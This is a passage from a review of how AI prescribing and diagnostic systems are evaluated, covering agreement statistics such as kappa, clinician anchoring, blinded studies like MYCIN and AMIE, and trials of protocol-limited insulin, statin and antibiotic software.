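Observed agreement is 96% if blind agreement is 95% and clinicians defer to the AI in a fifth of the remaining cases, but also if blind agreement is 88% and they defer in two-thirds of the remaining cases. An approve-or-reject study would give both systems the same score, although the second makes more than twice as many choices that a clinician would not have made.

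Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's answer helps only if researchers measure agreement against that first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an independent estimate before seeing the AI's. They then moved their final estimates toward the AI's, whether or not this improved accuracy, and gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. The effect was stronger under time pressure, which is a concern when physicians approve prescriptions in bulk.

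Clinicians can also move toward the software because it is right. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians met guidelines 50.5% of the time unaided and 70.0% after reading the AI's advice, although many of the cases were outside ordinary primary care. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports that breast cancer teams agreed with a guideline tool called OncoDoc2 in 72.9% of cases without using it and 93.4% with it. The increase may well have been an improvement, but the 93.4% figure is a poor measure of how often the teams would have reached the same decisions without the tool.

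The same ambiguity affects trends over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked scans on which AI detected a blood clot in the lungs. At first, radiologists reported no clot in nearly 30% of these cases, but by the second year this had fallen to about 13%. The radiologists may have become less critical of the AI, or they may have learned. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) provides some evidence of learning. It describes a tool that warns clinicians about likely mistakes. The share of visits that started with a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and stayed at 45–50% among those who could not.

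If physicians' approval rate climbs from 92% to 98% over several months of staged review, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Only improvement would justify less oversight. A second physician who decides a random sample of cases blind could help show which happened. The sample should include cases on which the system and the first physician agreed, as Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, because both may have made the same mistake.

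### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Two people who both approve nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither reads the requests. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

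Suppose a renewal system and a physician each approve 95% of requests. If their decisions were unrelated, both would approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of requests and both would refuse 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. If they actually agree on 96%, then:

κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095 ≈ 0.58

Now suppose that the system instead chooses among five drugs, and that it and the physician each use all five equally often. They would pick the same drug by chance 20% of the time, and the same 96% agreement gives:

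κ = (0.96 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.95

By a common rule of thumb, a kappa of 0.58 is moderate agreement and 0.95 is nearly perfect. How prescriptions are spread across the drugs matters more than how many drugs are on the list. If one of the five drugs accounts for 80% of prescriptions and the others for 5% each, chance agreement rises to 65% and kappa falls to 0.89. Readers can't tell which of these situations applies if a study reports only "96% agreement".

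Kappa has a well-known weakness. When one answer is very common, it can be low even though agreement is high. In an invented example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, an AI judge and clinicians label 100 medical notes as safe or unsafe. They disagree on ten, because the judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. If 50 notes are unsafe, the judge catches 90% of them and kappa is 0.80. If only five are unsafe, the judge catches none and kappa is slightly below zero, although agreement is 90% in both cases.

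Here the low kappa is a useful warning, but a few disagreements can also lower kappa sharply when a system is working well. Some statisticians prefer a coefficient called AC1, which is steadier when one answer dominates. But AC1 can stay high even when a judge performs badly. A judge that labels every note safe, and so misses all five unsafe ones, still gets an AC1 of about 0.95, although its kappa is zero.

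### Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and missing cases

No coefficient can replace the full table of decisions. For 1,000 requests, the renewal example looks like this:

| | Physician approves | Physician refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **System approves** | 930 | 20 |
| **System refuses** | 20 | 30 |

The system approves 20 of the 50 requests that the physician would refuse, so it misses 40% of the cases that most need catching, despite 96% agreement. If the physician is right, those 20 patients receive a drug they should not have, while the 20 wrong refusals mostly cause a delay and take some of a clinician's time.

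Kappa treats approving a prescription that a physician would refuse the same as refusing one that the physician would approve. Suppose a physician refuses ten of 100 requests and a system refuses only five of those ten. Kappa is 0.64. It is also 0.64 if the physician refuses five and the system refuses the same five plus five others. The first system approves five prescriptions that the physician would have refused, while the second only sends five extra patients to a clinician.

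Escalated cases are another problem because the system has made no treatment decision to compare, and researchers often leave them out. Zeltzer and colleagues excluded 133 visits in which the AI withheld its recommendations because its confidence was low. Counting these visits as non-matches would have lowered concordance from 56.8% to about 44%.

In one run, Bao and colleagues' diagnostic agent was confident in 269 of 546 emergency admissions and got 98.5% of those right. Its first choice was right in 87% of all 546 admissions. The 277 cases it would have passed to a clinician included 67 of its 71 errors, so the agent was good at identifying its doubtful cases.

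Both denominators are legitimate. The 98.5% figure measures how reliable the agent is when it acts alone, which is what a patient with an automated prescription needs to know. But a developer can raise it by escalating everything except the easiest cases, so the completion rate should be reported with it. If a system settles 700 of 1,000 requests and physicians agree with 672 of those decisions, its concordance is 96%, its completion rate is 70%, and physicians agree with its decisions on 67.2% of all requests.

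Excluding cases that the system recognizes as outside the approved list also changes which mistakes the agreement rate reveals. Cases it fails to recognize are still counted, and they count as agreement if a physician signs off on the listed drug.

### How often clinicians agree with each other

The fairest benchmark for agreement between clinicians and the software is agreement between clinicians, measured on the same patients under the same rules. If two dermatologists working independently choose the same acne treatment 70% of the time, 96% agreement between a dermatologist and the software would suggest that the dermatologist saw the software's answer first or that the scoring was lenient.

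Agreement between clinicians can be low. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), radiologists who graded images on a five-point scale reached a kappa of 0.181. This disagreement affected the study's conclusion. AI assistance seemed to help non-experts when the researchers scored them against one set of expert labels, but the effect was small and statistically uncertain against the panel's consensus. The physicians who graded decisions for Zeltzer and colleagues agreed much more, with an average kappa of 0.756 for their final scores. However, 116 of the 284 graded visits needed a third grader, and the graders discussed those cases before giving their final scores.

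A fair test would have two clinicians and the system decide the same cases independently. If the system agrees with each clinician about as often as the two clinicians agree with each other, its decisions are within the range of ordinary practice, although this doesn't show that ordinary practice is good.

### What zero harm in *n* cases means

A pilot may report that nobody came to serious harm. The 3/*n* limit for software tests without failures, called the rule of three, applies here too. To see why, let *p* be the true rate of serious harm. The probability of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

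(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100 cases without serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and after 250 cases about 1.2%. One serious harm in 100 cases would raise the 3% limit to about 4.7%.

In a pilot, the rule also depends on somebody noticing the harm. A week of follow-up would miss a kidney injury that develops over months. If a physician must approve every prescription, the absence of harm reflects the performance of the software and the physician together. The main measure of the software alone is how many dangerous prescriptions the physician stopped.

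### MYCIN's blinded evaluation

One of the oldest and best-designed comparisons tested MYCIN, a rule-based program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to choose antibiotics. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain, at the stage when doctors must treat before they know the cause.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know that one prescriber was a computer program, rated all 100 prescriptions in random order and a standard format. They marked each one as equivalent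 to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable, and the first two ratings counted as acceptable.

The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, which does not establish that the program was better. The results also show that a respected expert can score far below 100% under blind review. In one case, four raters would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four rejected that choice because they wanted a second antibiotic.

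Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the microbe that doctors eventually identified. All of MYCIN's prescriptions would have. The specialist with the highest acceptance rate missed a treatable infection, while the one with the lowest missed none. The hospital's own doctors also covered every infection, but partly by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those.

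### Watson for Oncology and local treatments

IBM developed Watson for Oncology in the 2010s with a New York cancer center. It sorted treatment options into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*). Many hospitals compared these options with their own cancer teams' decisions. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients. It counted a team's choice as consistent if Watson had listed it as "Recommended" or "For consideration".

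Agreement varied by country and cancer type. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists agreement rates for breast cancer of 93% in an Indian study, 76% in a Thai one and 79% in a Chinese one. For lung cancer, agreement was above 90% in all three countries. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement across 250 colorectal cancer cases at a single Shanghai hospital, but only 72% for stage II rectal cancer.

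Regional guidelines explained much of the disagreement in Thailand, and patients' finances were the main reason in China. Watson's options reflected US practice, which does not include some treatments that are routine elsewhere. East Asian oncologists often treat stomach cancer with S-1, an oral chemotherapy drug that the US has not approved. When a team's usual treatment isn't among the software's options, its recommendation cannot match theirs, however well it assesses the patient. Agreement measured in one country is therefore weak evidence of how a list will perform in another.

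### Doctronic's 500 urgent-care visits

The most relevant study for Utah's first pilot comes from Doctronic itself. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) analyzed 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. The AI interviewed each patient by text and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans were aligned in 99.2%. All the study's authors own shares in Doctronic.

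Both percentages came from the judgments of an OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-4.0, rather than from physicians. The model's instructions were lenient. Diagnoses counted as consistent if one was a complication of the other, and the instructions gave leg swelling and deep vein thrombosis as an example. Treatment plans could be consistent with different drugs and doses if the general approach was similar. A plan to test first could match a plan to treat immediately. The same model gave the paired notes an average similarity of only 6.1 out of 10.

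These instructions are far too loose for evaluating an automated prescriber, which must choose a drug and dose, though they may be reasonable for asking whether two clinicians broadly agree. Zeltzer and colleagues, who also studied virtual urgent care, found 56.8% agreement when the drug and dose had to match. The patients and software differed, but the scoring rules probably account for much of the gap between 56.8% and 99.2%.

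The clinicians also received the AI's note before each visit, which Hayat and colleagues acknowledge may have anchored them. Some of the sample notes suggest that clinicians may have relied on the AI's plan directly. In one, the AI ranked a viral sore throat first and suggested amoxicillin if a test confirmed strep. The clinician diagnosed strep, and the clinician's plan was only to review the "plan of care from intake" and give follow-up instructions. The judge counted the two plans as aligned. If the intake plan was the AI's, the study was partly comparing the AI with itself.

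A physician reviewed 97 pairs whose top diagnoses the judge had not matched (two more than the 81% figure implies). The physician preferred the AI's note in 35, the clinician's in nine and neither in 17. In the remaining 36, the diagnoses were the same, and counting those as matches would raise the 81% to about 88%. But nobody systematically reviewed the matches, so any pairs wrongly counted as matches went undetected. Blinding was also impractical because the reviewer could easily recognize the AI's notes.

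AI judges remain weak at some of the relevant tasks. A safety review has to find omissions such as a missing warning or an overlooked drug, but Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete medical note from one with a fact removed. In another evaluation, judges given a pass-or-fail instruction passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

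Hayat and colleagues found no invented diagnoses or unsupported treatments in the 500 visits. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such errors at 0.6%, close to the 0.7% they report. They state the main limitation, that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy."

Even a perfect urgent-care study would provide little evidence about renewals. Sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis were the most common conditions in these visits. The AI's notes listed ordinary high blood pressure as the main diagnosis in only nine of the 500 visits, and an underactive thyroid in five. Urgent care mainly tests diagnosis, whereas a renewal mainly requires noticing when a familiar drug has become unsuitable. The urgent-care study also had no approve-or-refuse decision, so it did not measure how often the system would wrongly approve a renewal.

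### The best recent study with blinded graders

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a system based on Gemini 2.5 models, at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The clinicians received the chat and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but not its management plan. The analysis covered the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

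Three physicians independently rated each pair of diagnosis lists and management plans, without knowing which came from AMIE. To hide the source, the researchers cut each pair of lists to the same length and used an AI model to put the plans into a common format. When asked to guess the source as a test of the blinding, the physicians were right 59% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%). They may have picked up some clues, but the result is compatible with chance.

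The graders rated AMIE and the clinicians similarly on the quality of diagnoses and on the appropriateness and safety of plans. They preferred the clinicians' plans for practicality and cost-effectiveness. The similar safety ratings do not prove that the two were equally safe, because 98 patients are too few to reveal rare dangers. Supervising physicians watched all 100 chats and never had to stop one, but by the rule of three, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

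This team also followed patients for longer than Hayat and colleagues did. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output used the medical records to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases and had it in first place in 56%. For 52 of the 98 patients, however, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which sometimes rested on the original clinician's judgment. In those cases, comparing AMIE's list with the final diagnosis was closer to measuring agreement again than to checking the list against an independent answer. AMIE's list may also have influenced the clinicians' diagnoses, although they did not copy their plans directly from AMIE.

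The AMIE study is a model for testing a list-limited prescriber. It is not evidence that one works, because AMIE was not choosing from an approved list and nobody acted on its plans.

### Why agreement is not correctness

An AI system and a clinician can agree and both be wrong. Both may rely on a patient who forgets to mention a drug, or follow an outdated guideline. As a rough measure of how often both decisions are poor, Zeltzer and colleagues reported that graders rated both the AI's recommendation and the physician's decision as inadequate or potentially harmful in about 5% of visits. A study that measured only agreement would count some of those visits as successes.

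When an AI disagrees with a physician, the AI's decision can be the better one. The graders in that study, who knew which decisions were the AI's, rated its recommendations higher than the physician's decisions in 20.8% of visits and lower in 11.3%. K Health funded the research and its employees took part in the grading, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But a system trained to maximize agreement would lose whatever advantage it had in such cases, because it would learn to copy physicians' unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions along with their good decisions.

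A serious argument for agreement studies is that harmful outcomes are rare and slow to measure. Suppose clinicians' renewals seriously harm 1 patient in 1,000 and a system's renewals harm 2. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference would need about 23,500 patients in each group. The strokes that good blood pressure treatment prevents may be years away. Requiring outcome data before any use would keep the software out of practice for a long time, and patients who run out of medication while waiting for an appointment come to harm too. Medicine also already holds human prescribers to the standard of clinicians' judgment.

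Outcomes such as deaths and strokes can take years to measure, which is a good reason to use agreement with clinicians early on, when the main aim is to catch a system that makes obviously bad choices. It is a weaker reason to accept the easiest kind of agreement study, since a second physician can decide a few hundred cases blind in weeks. Some other outcomes can also be measured sooner. A potassium test can reveal a problem within weeks of a spironolactone renewal. An acne service that already collects photographs could ask dermatologists to compare each patient's skin before treatment and after three months, without telling them whether the AI or a clinician chose the cream.

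## Trials of automated treatment confined to a fixed protocol

Blood sugar and cholesterol respond to treatment within days or weeks, so researchers can test automated treatment of diabetes or high cholesterol by measuring outcomes instead of agreement with clinicians. The systems they have tested could do very little, and most could only adjust the dose of a drug that a clinician had already chosen.

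### A voice assistant that adjusts insulin

People with type 2 diabetes who start long-acting insulin usually begin with a low dose and raise it in steps (titration) until their blood sugar before breakfast reaches a target. The rules are simple, but the dose often changes only at clinic visits, which are three to six months apart. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a program for Amazon's Alexa smart speaker that adjusted the dose between visits.

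The patient's clinician first set the starting dose, the target range and the rules for changing the dose. Each day the patient reported a blood sugar reading and recent insulin use, and the program applied the rules to calculate the next dose. The program also had emergency instructions for very high and very low readings, but it could not choose another drug. The AI handled only the conversation.

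The eight-week trial's analysis covered 32 patients from four Stanford clinics, of whom 16 used the program and 16 received usual care. Thirteen program users reached their target, compared with four patients under usual care. The median program user took 15 days to reach it. Average morning blood sugar fell by 46 mg/dL with the program and rose by 23 mg/dL under usual care. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this rise may have exaggerated the program's benefit.

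The limit on the program's actions probably explains little of this success. On average, the program changed each patient's dose 7.3 times, while clinicians in the other group changed it 1.6 times. A nurse who phoned patients every day and applied the same rules might have done just as well.

Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. Program users had 11 milder episodes, after which the program lowered the dose. The other group recorded 10 but kept much patchier logs, so it may have had more. Sixteen patients are far too few to rule out serious harm, because the true rate of severe episodes over eight weeks could still be as high as 17%.

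Clinicians also changed settings, including the target range and maximum dose, for three of the 16 program users and raised the dose of a fourth. The good results therefore came from a fixed protocol that clinicians monitored and could edit.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a commercial app called UpDoc in December 2025. It divides the work in the same way, with a language model talking to the patient and a fixed algorithm calculating the dose, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable" because the clearance rests on the app's similarity to an older device, along with software checks and usability tests. The FDA also accepted a plan for future changes that lets the company raise the maximum dose clinicians can configure.

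### Software against specialists

Usual care is easy to beat if clinicians rarely adjust the dose. Two other trials compared software with physicians who were actively adjusting insulin.

In 2020, Revital Nimri and colleagues published a six-month trial in people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. Software guided the dose changes in one group and physicians in the other. The software group's time in the target blood sugar range was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the physician group's by more than a preset margin. The software group also had fewer severe adverse events, according to *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*. This review reports 108 participants, while *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports 122. Either number is too small to compare rare harms reliably. The developers did not fully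 disclose the algorithm, so outsiders cannot easily check what limits it places on doses.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested an AI system trained on health records. Endocrinologists chose one of three insulin regimens for each patient, and the AI could set only the doses for the next 24 hours. The trial covered 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, either the AI or a specialist with more than ten years of experience set each patient's doses.

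Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 8.0) excluded the 6-point disadvantage that the researchers had defined as unacceptable. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar.

Physicians had to confirm the AI's doses, and they adopted 752 of its 760 recommendations. The results therefore mostly reflect the AI's decisions, although one dangerous dose among the eight they rejected could matter more than hundreds of good ones. The results are good evidence that software can adjust a dose over a few days, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the drug, since physicians had already chosen it before the AI started.

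### One statin at one dose

The TACTiC study tested a web tool for deciding whether a person should start taking 5 mg a day of rosuvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024), users entered their medical history, other drugs, blood pressure and cholesterol, and were told they could use the statin, could not use it or should ask a doctor. Users told to ask a doctor could buy it once they confirmed that they had asked. Everyone had to answer a shorter set of questions before reordering.

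Concordance between the tool's assessment and a clinician's was one of the main endpoints. A clinician interviewed each participant and judged their eligibility without knowing what they had told the tool. The two assessments matched for 1,085 of 1,196 participants (90.7%), according to PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility* (2024). After six months, they matched in 98.1% of cases.

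In the study, LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5% over six months. There was no comparison group, according to AstraZeneca's *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, but doctors already know how rosuvastatin affects cholesterol, so the fall is good evidence that people took their tablets. The fall does not show how many heart attacks the tool would prevent.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem for judging harm. Side effects or other medical problems led 7.1% of participants to stop the drug, and 27 had serious adverse events, including one sudden death. The investigators attributed none of the serious events to the drug but had no untreated group to check this against. AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, funded the study.

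The tool also refused the statin to 10,332 (82%) of the 12,624 people who completed the assessment, according to Halsey (2024), in *Novel Web Tool Determines Consumer Eligibility for OTC Statin*. Only the others could go on to see a clinician, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use*, so the 90.7% figure does not cover wrong refusals. If 5% of the refusals were wrong, more than 500 people who should have had the drug went without it, nearly five times the 111 disagreements that the study counted.

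An earlier study by the same researchers did include people who should not take the drug, and the tool refused a high percentage of them, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy*. That eases the concern about wrong approvals, but a correct refusal can still leave someone untreated. A person who has had a heart attack usually needs stronger statin treatment than 5 mg of rosuvastatin, and benefits from a refusal only if it leads them to a doctor.

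FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) has since created a way to sell drugs without a prescription to buyers who pass a check of this kind. The statin could be the first drug sold this way, according to Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step*.

### Four antibiotics and a replay of old records

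Nolla's acne service has to choose among several drugs. The closest older study, *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* (Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues, 2020), describes software that chose among four antibiotics for urinary tract infections. US guidelines recommend nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as first-line treatments. The other two, ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin, are second-line because they can injure tendons and encourage resistant bacteria.

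The software used a patient's health record to predict how likely her bacteria were to resist each drug. Physicians could decide what risk of failure to accept to avoid a second-line drug. MIT News' *Algorithm reduces use of riskier antibiotics for UTIs* gives 10% as a plausible threshold for urinary tract infections and 1% for some bloodstream infections, which are far more likely to kill.

The researchers trained the software on records of 10,053 women and tested it on records of 3,629 women treated later at the same two Boston hospitals, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment*. They compared what the software would have chosen with what clinicians had prescribed, and none of the women were treated on the software's advice.

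A replay works much better here than it does for sepsis, because a laboratory can test one urine sample against all four antibiotics. The test reveals whether the bacteria resist the drugs the patient never took. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) covers methods for data of this kind. The error rate of any policy *π* is then a simple average over *n* patients:

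error rate = (1/*n*) Σ *r*(*xᵢ*, *π*(*xᵢ*))

Here *π*(*xᵢ*) is the drug the policy picks for patient *i*, and *r* is 1 if her bacteria resist that drug and 0 if they don't. Researchers can include patients whose doctors chose a different drug, without guessing what would have happened.

The software chose a second-line drug for 11% of patients, 67% less often than clinicians. It chose a drug the bacteria resisted in 9.8% of cases, 18% less often than clinicians, whose rate was therefore about 12%. In 1,157 cases, the software chose a first-line drug where clinicians had prescribed a second-line one. The bacteria were susceptible to the software's choice in 1,066 of these cases, but the other 91 women would have received a drug their bacteria resisted.

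Following the guidelines as closely as possible would have produced an error rate of 10.7%, according to CIDRAP. A good written rule about which drug to try first would therefore have achieved more than half of the software's improvement over clinicians on this measure, without machine learning.

The replay cannot show whether patients would have recovered faster or had fewer side effects, whether doctors would have followed the advice, or how resistance would change if a hospital prescribed differently. It covers only women whose samples a laboratory had tested. If a woman's bacteria resisted all four drugs, every choice counted as an error, but the replay did not show whether a fifth antibiotic would have worked. The researchers told MIT News that only a randomized trial could settle how useful the software is.

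### A language model that adjusts heart failure drugs

Navarese, Leader and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization*, gave a language model more to decide. Their patients had recently been diagnosed with a form of heart failure in which the heart pumps too weakly. Clinicians treat it with a combination of several classes of drug, and have to start them and raise the doses quickly while monitoring blood pressure, kidney function and potassium.

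At each visit, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the patient's latest results and relevant passages from treatment guidelines. It could recommend starting a drug, changing its dose or waiting. The researchers set hard limits, such as a minimum blood pressure for certain drugs, but wrote at least some of them into the model's instructions rather than separate code. If the patient had a warning sign such as fainting or high potassium, the system was supposed to withhold any dose increase and refer the patient to a clinician. Staff without medical training ran the visits, and a cardiologist reviewed every recommendation remotely before anyone acted on it.

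The trial randomly assigned 60 patients at an English hospital to this system or to usual care. After 12 weeks, patients in the AI group were receiving better treatment in every drug class. They also had lower levels of a blood marker of heart strain and fewer hospital admissions. The cardiologists did not disagree with the AI on safety.

These results are encouraging, but the AI group also had visits every two weeks, more often than the hospital could normally offer. As with the voice assistant, the extra attention may explain much of the benefit. With about 30 patients per group, a few admissions could change the comparison considerably.

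*Retrospective comparison of ChatGPT-4 treatment recommendations with real-world physician management* provides less direct evidence about outcomes in patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Patients whose cardiologists had prescribed what ChatGPT-4 would have recommended had better blood pressure control after a month. However, the AI had no influence on their treatment, and patients who suit a standard combination of drugs may be easier to treat.

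### No trial of a closed list against an open one

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to the same AI prescriber with or without an approved list. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews randomized trials of AI in insulin treatment, based on a search up to July 2026. None of the seven trials it includes made this comparison.

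The closest of the seven compared two automated insulin systems for people with type 1 diabetes who exercise. One made predefined reductions in insulin after the user confirmed that they were exercising. The other adjusted insulin continuously, using heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch. During a 12-hour session in a clinic, participants spent 2.5% of the time with low blood sugar on the predefined reductions and 1.3% on the continuous system, a difference that chance could easily explain. Over the full 76 hours, they spent 75.5% of the time in the target range on the predefined reductions and 71.2% on the continuous system. The two systems also used different control algorithms and shared a safety feature that suspended insulin when it predicted low blood sugar. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what a list contributes, and none about choosing between drugs.

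Another trial in the review suggests that patients may be more willing to accept doses from a fixed method. Participants accepted 93.5% of mealtime doses from a standard calculator, but 78.7% of those from one that adapted to their past results. The adaptive calculator did not improve their blood sugar control.

Researchers could test an approved list directly by assigning one group of patients to an AI limited to the list and another group to the same AI without it. A physician would have to check every prescription in both groups, so the researchers would compare how many dangerous proposals the physician stopped in each. They would also follow the patients whose treatment did not work.

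### Trial entry criteria as a hidden eligibility check

Each of these studies also excluded many of the patients most likely to need something the system was not permitted to do.

| Study | Permitted actions | Who was not included |
|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues | Change the dose of one insulin | Pump users, non-English speakers, people who could not use the device at home |
| Nimri's 2020 trial | Recommend changes to pump doses | People under 10 or over 21, people without a pump |
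| Ying and colleagues | Set doses within three insulin regimens | Pregnant or breastfeeding women, surgical patients, people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease |
| TACTiC | Approve or refuse one statin dose, or refer to a doctor | People under 20 or over 75, people who had worked in health care, people who could not read English |
| Kanjilal and colleagues | Choose one of four antibiotics | People with complicated infections |
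| Navarese and colleagues | Start, adjust or defer heart failure drugs | People with earlier heart failure, advanced kidney disease or dementia |

Navarese and colleagues would have excluded the 70-year-old man with heart failure and failing kidneys because of his earlier heart failure, and also because of his kidney disease if it was advanced. They excluded nine of the 75 patients they screened, five for earlier heart failure and three for advanced kidney disease.

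Exclusions like these are sensible in an early trial because they protect the people at greatest risk. But a trial with no out-of-list cases cannot show what the system does with them. Random assignment does not solve this, because it makes the two groups similar to each other without adding the missing cases.

Suppose that a share *e* of the patients who use a service would have qualified for its trial. If *h*₁ is the average harm to those patients and *h*₂ the average harm to everyone else, then:

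average harm in practice = *e* *h*₁ + (1 − *e*) *h*₂

A trial measures the rate of harm only among patients who meet its entry criteria (*h*₁). Suppose serious harm affects 1 in 1,000 patients who would have qualified and 30 in 1,000 who would not. If 10% of users would not have qualified, the rate in practice is 3.9 in 1,000, about four times the trial's estimate. Enrolling more patients under the same criteria would not correct this error.

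A service can narrow this gap by using its trial's entry criteria as its own eligibility check. The check has to work as well as the trial's screening did, which may be difficult. Navarese's team recruited from hospital wards, where staff had test results and could see the patient. An online service may have to rely on what patients report about themselves, and some people with failing kidneys do not know it.

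TACTiC comes closest to testing this step, because its web tool made most of the eligibility decisions. But 110,712 of the 133,744 people whom the researchers first assessed failed an initial screening or dropped out before they received a link to the tool. A better trial of an automated prescriber would let the software screen everyone who applies, have a clinician independently assess a random sample of those it refuses, and follow them to see whether they get treatment elsewhere.

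## Tests in which the right answer is missing from the options

The trials of fixed protocols mostly excluded patients who needed something the software could not do. Researchers can simulate such cases by removing the correct answer from a medical exam question. If an AI model then picks one of the remaining answers, it has made the same mistake as a prescriber that fails to notice when a patient needs something that isn't on its list.

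### Exam questions with the answer removed

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI models on questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It replaced the correct answer in 100 questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them, and the models answered the original and altered versions of those 68.

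One question describes a three-week-old boy whose left forefoot turns inward but straightens when the doctor tickles the side of the foot. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* explains that this condition usually resolves on its own, so the correct answer was reassurance. The other options were a brace and two operations. When "None of the other answers" replaced reassurance, a model that chose any other option was recommending unnecessary treatment.

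| Model | Correct, original questions | Correct, answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy. The figures are imprecise because the test had only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's nine-point drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

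Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would do equally well on both versions, so the drop suggests that the models rely on familiar patterns. That probably explains part of the drop, but the altered questions are also harder, because the model must rule out every other option instead of just recognizing the right one. A model that always chose "none" would score 100% on the altered questions, and the experiment could not measure how often a model would reject a list containing the right answer, because the original questions had no "none" option.

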